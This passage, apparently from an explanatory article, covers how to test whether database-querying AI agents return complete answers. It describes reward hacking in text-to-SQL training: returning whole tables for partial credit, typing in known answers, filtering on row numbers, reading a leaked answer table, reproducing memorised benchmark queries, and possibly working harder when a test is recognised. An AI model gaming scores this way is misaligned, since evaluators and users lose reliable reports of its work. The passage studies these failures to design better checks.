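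The second result may happen to be complete, but the statement can't guarantee it.

A query that combines tables can give an incomplete answer even when one of the tables has all the relevant rows. In Razniewski's example, a school has two students, John and Mary, and one teacher, Bob. The available table of people lists John and Mary but not Bob, so it is complete for students. The table of students lists only John. A query for people who are students uses both tables, so it returns John but not Mary. To guarantee a complete result, the school would need a second statement that the table of students is complete.

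Razniewski shows that most versions of this problem reduce to query containment, so the methods that compare an agent's query with a reference can also test whether a completeness statement covers a query. For the March request, the program would check whether the statement covers every row the query needs. The theory applies to queries that only select and combine rows, which excludes a search for customers who received nothing.

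Later in the story about the school administrator in Bolzano, her colleagues decide to record which schools have submitted their data, and a program then puts a green or red flag beside each figure in her software. During the first demonstration, the program crashes on a blank grade. A grade can be blank because the course has no grades or because the teacher hasn't decided yet, so the database administrator has to change the tables to distinguish the two cases. The wholesaler would have to do the same for blank shipping dates like the one on order 5109. Nutt and Razniewski's *Completeness of Queries over SQL Databases* extends the theory to databases with both missing rows and blank values.

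Marking a whole answer as complete or incomplete can be too coarse. Razniewski, Korn and colleagues, in *Identifying the Extent of Completeness of Query Answers over Partially Complete Databases*, look at which parts of an answer are complete. An agent asked for all March orders could then say that the list is complete for the North but may be missing orders from other regions.

One completeness statement about the North covers every query that needs only northern orders. But the statement is about the data, so it doesn't establish that the agent understood the request. If the agent filters on `labelled_on`, its query will return every northern order labelled in March, and the program will show a green flag even though the query answers the wrong question. The flag also doesn't show whether the agent left orders out of its reply.

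A completeness statement can also be false. If the wholesaler declares its March orders complete on 1 April and a clerk enters five more on 2 April, every answer that relied on the statement in between was wrongly guaranteed to be complete. Razniewski suggests checking such statements against the state of the process that produces the data. For example, the wholesaler's software could declare March complete only after the warehouse has matched every parcel it handed to the courier with an order in the table.

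## How can an agent score well without answering completely?

An agent can score well on incomplete answers, even without intending to cheat, if the score measures something other than completeness, the correct answer leaks, the agent works harder in tests than in ordinary use, or it leaves out only a few records that happen to matter most.

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a model writes many queries, a program scores each one, and the model becomes more likely to write queries like those that scored well. If a query can score well without finding everything, training may teach the model to write more queries like it.

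### Rewards for partial answers

An agent scored on completeness alone does best by returning the whole table. Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, saw something similar when they trained two models to query a database of athletes' medals. A query earned 1 point for running, up to 100 more for a partly correct result, and a further 1,000 for an exact match.

In one question, the task was to find the city where Shevon Jemie Lai had won the most medals. The correct answer was Kuala Lumpur, but CodeGemma, one of the two models, returned all her medals, with every city and tournament. This earned 101 points, so the partial score apparently gave full credit to any result that contained the right city. An exact match would have earned 1,101, but the broad query could be reused for the next athlete by changing only the name, and training kept reinforcing it. Kulkarni and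 Srikumar don't report how often CodeGemma did this, and the other model didn't do it. CodeGemma's share of exact matches hardly changed during training, from 49.5% to 49.7%.

Developers use partial credit because a weak model rarely earns an all-or-nothing reward and so learns little from it. *Progress-SQL* (2026) describes recent rewards based on the share of matching columns and cells. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2025) argues that more detailed rewards can encourage models to exploit them. It gives a reward of 1 for a matching result, 0.1 for a query that runs but returns a different result, and 0 otherwise.

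Scoring completeness and precision together removes the advantage of returning everything. If 40 orders shipped in March, a reply that lists all 4,000 orders has an F1 score of about 0.02. But someone has to establish which extra items are wrong, which usually requires a reference answer.

F1 still rewards hedging. Suppose the agent can't tell whether to use `shipped_on` or `labelled_on`. If it picks one at random, it scores either 1 or 0.92, which averages 0.96. If it lists every order that meets either condition, it returns all 40 correct orders and two wrong ones, and scores 0.98. The longer list may even be the better reply for a user who mainly fears omissions, provided the agent explains what it did.

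### Rewards for a matching result

A wrong query can return the right result by coincidence, and reinforcement learning then rewards the mistake. When Zhu, Choi and colleagues trained a model this way, about a third of the rewards went to wrong queries, and that share did not fall as the model improved.

Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, tested which queries would earn a reward if they were checked on only one database. They generated shop databases and 1,302 questions, then wrote correct queries, queries with realistic mistakes and queries designed to cheat. They ran each query on the original database and then on hidden copies with changed data, where it had to match the reference every time.

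| Type of query | Number | Full marks on one database | Full marks with hidden copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic mistake | 1,814 | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer typed in as a constant | 1,302 | 100% | 0% |
| Filter on the row numbers behind the correct answer | 235 | 100% | 23% |
| Returns no rows | 1,302 | 0% | 0% |
| Correct query | 2,847 | 100% | 100% |

Rai and colleagues wrote three kinds of cheating query. Overall, 54.1% were rewarded when checked on one database, and 1.9% when checked with copies of it. The first figure depends on how many of each kind they wrote, so it is a poor guide to how often a real agent would succeed by cheating. The queries that returned nothing failed because the researchers had excluded questions whose correct answer was empty.

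The researchers read 48 wrong attempts by their own agents and found no typed-in answers, only ordinary mistakes. The most common, in 11 of the 48, was using the order date instead of the payment date, much like using `labelled_on` instead of `shipped_on`. But the model was small and was instructed not to type in values, so a more capable agent under other instructions might behave differently.

Lucky matches can still become more common during training. In one run on 36 hard questions, where most of the model's initial successes were lucky, the share of attempts that passed on the original database but failed on a copy rose from 58.8% to 72.9%. In a second run, where the reward also required a match on the copies, the share stayed at about 53%. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be partly chance.

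Hidden copies have not yet been shown to produce better agents. In the main experiment, agents trained with them answered 8.4% of new questions correctly, compared with 11.7% for agents trained on one database. This doesn't settle which method is better, because each method had only three training runs and the hidden copies did better in one of them. The two rewards disagreed on only 5–7% of attempts, so the copies added little to the training signal.

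During evaluation, the altered copies of the database added only about a thousandth of a second of computing time per attempt. Most of the work is in writing a program that changes the data without breaking the company's rules, such as the rule that a refund needs an earlier payment. A single larger database is simpler to make. In the same test, only 7.8% of the realistic mistakes got full marks with it, but every typed-in answer and every filter on row numbers still passed.

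An agent can also score well by always giving the same answer if that answer is correct for most of the questions. Rai and colleagues found that the scoring program of AgentTune, a public training tool, gave a meaningless query that returned "yes" the same marks as a query that looked up the answer whenever "yes" was correct, as it was for 314 of their 360 yes-or-no questions. AgentTune's maintainers have since fixed the fault. Balancing the answers would also have made this trick less effective, but it would have required writing more questions whose answer is "no".

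### Mistakes that never change the score

Suppose the agent joins the orders to the customer table although the request doesn't need the join. The join changes nothing on a test copy where every customer has an entry, but on live data it drops the orders of any customer missing from that table.

Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, work out what training does about such a mistake. For a reward *R* and a type of error *e*, they define the reward's sensitivity as

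$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ absent}]\,\right|.$$

If queries with and without an error receive the same average reward, the reward's sensitivity to that error is zero and training doesn't systematically remove it. In a simulation, faulty joins that never changed the result stayed at 20% of queries after 2,000 training steps, while faulty conditions fell from 30% to 0.4%. The simulation assumes that the faulty joins don't affect the reward, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it on a real model.

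Nair and colleagues propose adding automatic checks for suspicious joins and conditions to the reward. They estimate from published results that checks that don't use a language model take about 30 milliseconds per query and detect 45–60% of errors in meaning. The checks also give false alarms. For the wholesaler, a test copy of the database with some missing customers would reveal the fault directly.

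### References in the training data

A model that has seen a benchmark's reference queries during training may reproduce them when tested. Spider's development questions and reference queries have been public since 2018. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports that language models could reproduce some Spider examples word for word, including table names that weren't in the prompt. Models that reproduced more examples also had higher execution accuracy, with a correlation of 0.88. But newer models may both have memorized more of the examples and write better SQL, so the correlation doesn't show how much memorization raised accuracy.

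*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorised questions by rewording them. GPT-5 wrote ten new versions of each question, and a program ranked them by how much their sentence structure differed from the original. Six other models then answered the original and reworded questions. On Spider, every model's accuracy fell by more than 10 to 15 percentage points for the rewordings that differed most, but on BIRD, which dates from 2023, accuracy hardly changed.

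Some of the drop on Spider may come from rewordings that changed the meaning. In a sample of 100 Spider questions, people judged just over 85% of the rewordings equivalent to the originals. But distant rewordings were no less faithful than close ones, so changes in meaning don't easily explain why accuracy kept falling. The stable results on BIRD don't prove that the models had never seen it, since a model that remembers an answer might still recognise a reworded question.

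Rewording a request is an easy check because the reference stays the same, though someone should confirm that the meaning hasn't changed. New requests are a stronger test. *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a new dataset, Termite, for this purpose, and Safarzadeh and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 did much worse on it than on Spider. A new dataset may also be harder, which could explain a lower score.

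Replacing all the requests for each new version of an agent takes a lot of time. If each reference takes an hour, 500 new requests for each of 20 versions would take 10,000 hours, six times as long as having a person review every answer. An evaluator can save time by keeping one set private and replacing requests only when they may have leaked, for example because the evaluator sent them to an outside company that keeps its users' inputs.

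### Answers the agent can find during the test

An agent may also be able to look up the correct answer. To test this, Rai and colleagues added a table called `saved_reports`, which contained the correct answers to half of the questions about each database. Their model never opened the table in 360 attempts. After they included examples of reading the table in its training, the model opened it in 16.9% of test attempts.

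Reinforcement learning then reduced this to about 2%, with or without hidden copies. On one database, reading the table earned an average reward of 0.65, while other attempts earned 0.88, so the shortcut offered no advantage. The researchers note that a more informative test would use questions the model can't solve honestly.

A company's agent can legitimately use an old report as a source, but the report leaves out everything entered since someone saved it. An evaluator should store the references under a separate account that the agent can't access. This has little downside unless another part of the test needs the references.

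### Simulated users who reveal too much

Some tests let the agent ask questions before it answers. If a request for "March orders" doesn't say which date to use, the agent can ask whether the user means the label date or the shipping date. Hiring people to reply would be slow, so evaluators often use a simulated user. The simulated user may tell the agent which column and condition to use, which a real manager might not know.

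Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, measured how much this helps. From five existing datasets they built six new ones, with 8,380 requests in total, most of which have a known ambiguity. One model asks the questions and a second writes the query from the conversation. The study compares simulated users of these kinds:

| Simulated user | How it replies | What it may reveal |
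|---|---|---|
| Fixed-response program | Matches the question's wording to a known ambiguity and returns a stored reply | Only the stored reply |
| Language model without the reference query | Writes a reply from notes about the ambiguities | Points the agent didn't ask about |
| Language model with the reference query | Writes a reply from the notes and the query | Parts of the correct query as well |

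Ghoroghchian and colleagues measured the effect of the language model's wording by replacing its replies with stored ones that covered the same points. With Qwen3-14B as the simulated user, success with the model's own replies ranged from 0.4 points lower to 7.0 points higher than with the stored ones, depending on the dataset.

Letting language models see the reference query raised this measure by up to 7.1 points compared with models that couldn't see it. Across five datasets and two models, the increase was statistically clear in six of the ten comparisons. When a scripted questioner asked about every ambiguity and requested the exact SQL, the increase reached 10.4 points. No change was detected on the smallest dataset.

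These effects are smaller than the benefit of asking good questions. With the fixed-response program on the main BIRD-based dataset, success rose from 26.3% without questions to 66.7% with them. But a seven-point difference could easily change which of two agents ranks higher.

A lenient simulated user can also give credit for questions that ask nothing specific. The researchers tested this with a script that only alternated between "Could you clarify what you want?" and "Please elaborate." On the development part of the same dataset, Gemma-3-27B credited the script with identifying 74% of the ambiguities, while Qwen3-14B credited it with 8%. Scoring questions with Gemma would therefore give high marks to an agent that had not understood the request.

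The fixed-response program prevents most of this, but someone has to write a reply for each ambiguity in advance. It can also fail to answer a sensible question because the wording doesn't match. A language model that isn't given the reference query is more flexible, though its notes may still reveal parts of the answer.

### Agents that recognise a test

If an agent recognises that it is being tested, it may check its work more thoroughly than it does for ordinary requests. Its score would then be accurate for the test but would overstate how complete its answers are in daily use. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often this happens with database agents.

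An evaluator can take test requests from real use and compare the test score with an audit of live answers. If an agent scores 98% for completeness in the test and 90% in the audit, the test overstates how complete its live answers are, whether because the agent recognized the test or because the test requests were easier. Each audited answer needs a reference answer or a careful review, and the reviewers need access to real data.

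### When the missing record is the important one

An average completeness of 99% over 1,000 answers could mean that 400 answers each omit one of 40 orders, or that ten answers are empty, with the rest complete in either case. A single answer that is 99% complete can also have a serious gap.

Suppose a user asks for all unpaid orders. There are 100, of which 99 are worth €1,000 each and one is worth €101,000. If the agent leaves out the large one, its answer is 99% complete by number but only 49.5% complete by value. An evaluator can give each item *i* a weight $w_i$ and calculate

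$$\text{weighted completeness} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap B} w_i}{\sum_{i \in B} w_i}.$$

Someone who knows the business has to choose the weights before seeing the replies, and money isn't always the right measure. In a search for customers who received a faulty product, every omission may be serious. Weights also let an agent omit small items with little effect on its score, so the evaluator should report the unweighted score too.

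An agent can omit records selectively without intending to. If its query matches only one date format, it will miss the records of every office that uses another. Calculating completeness separately for each office would reveal this, provided the test includes enough records from each.

### How many omissions an audit catches

If an evaluator checks a random 5% of answers, the chance of catching at least one of 20 answers with omissions is

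$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%,$$

provided that the auditor always notices. If the auditor notices only four faults in eleven, like the students who read whole queries, the chance falls to about 31%. Even with a perfect auditor, the evaluator would have to check about 14% of answers to raise it to 95%.

For an agent that handles 200 requests a day, auditing 5% of them means 10 audits a day, and auditing 14% means 28. At ten minutes each, 28 audits take nearly five hours.

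A random audit is much worse at catching a single important omission, because it has only a 5% chance of selecting the answer that contains it. The evaluator could instead audit every important answer and spend the remaining time on a random sample. If six of the 200 answers are important, auditing all six leaves four audits for the other 194. The chance of catching at least one of 20 faulty answers among those 194 then falls to about a third.

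### Planting records

Invented records that expose a faulty query can also test the written reply, as long as they belong in the answer. For the March request, an evaluator could add an order like 5107, an order that left late on 31 March, and an order whose customer is not in the customer table. If the reply omits any of these, the evaluator can tell it is incomplete without knowing the rest of the answer.

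Rai and colleagues tested a similar idea by moving existing records. In one copy of their data, they moved half of one year's orders to the first or last day of that year, and half of the other year's orders to dates just outside it. The share of queries with date mistakes that earned full marks fell from 92.1% to 32.9%, and none of 1,554 correct queries failed.

If an agent misses each record of a certain kind with probability *q*, independently, the chance that its reply omits at least one of *k* planted records of that kind is $1-(1-q)^k$. With ten planted records, this chance is about 80% if *q* is 15%, but only about 10% if *q* is 1%. Planting records therefore works best for catching mistakes that affect a whole group, such as missing every order labelled in February. It can't show whether the agent misses a kind of record that nobody thought to plant.

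The planted orders need believable customers and dates, or the agent may treat them differently from real ones. They should go in a test copy of the database, because in the live one they would distort the sales figures and warehouse staff might try to ship them.
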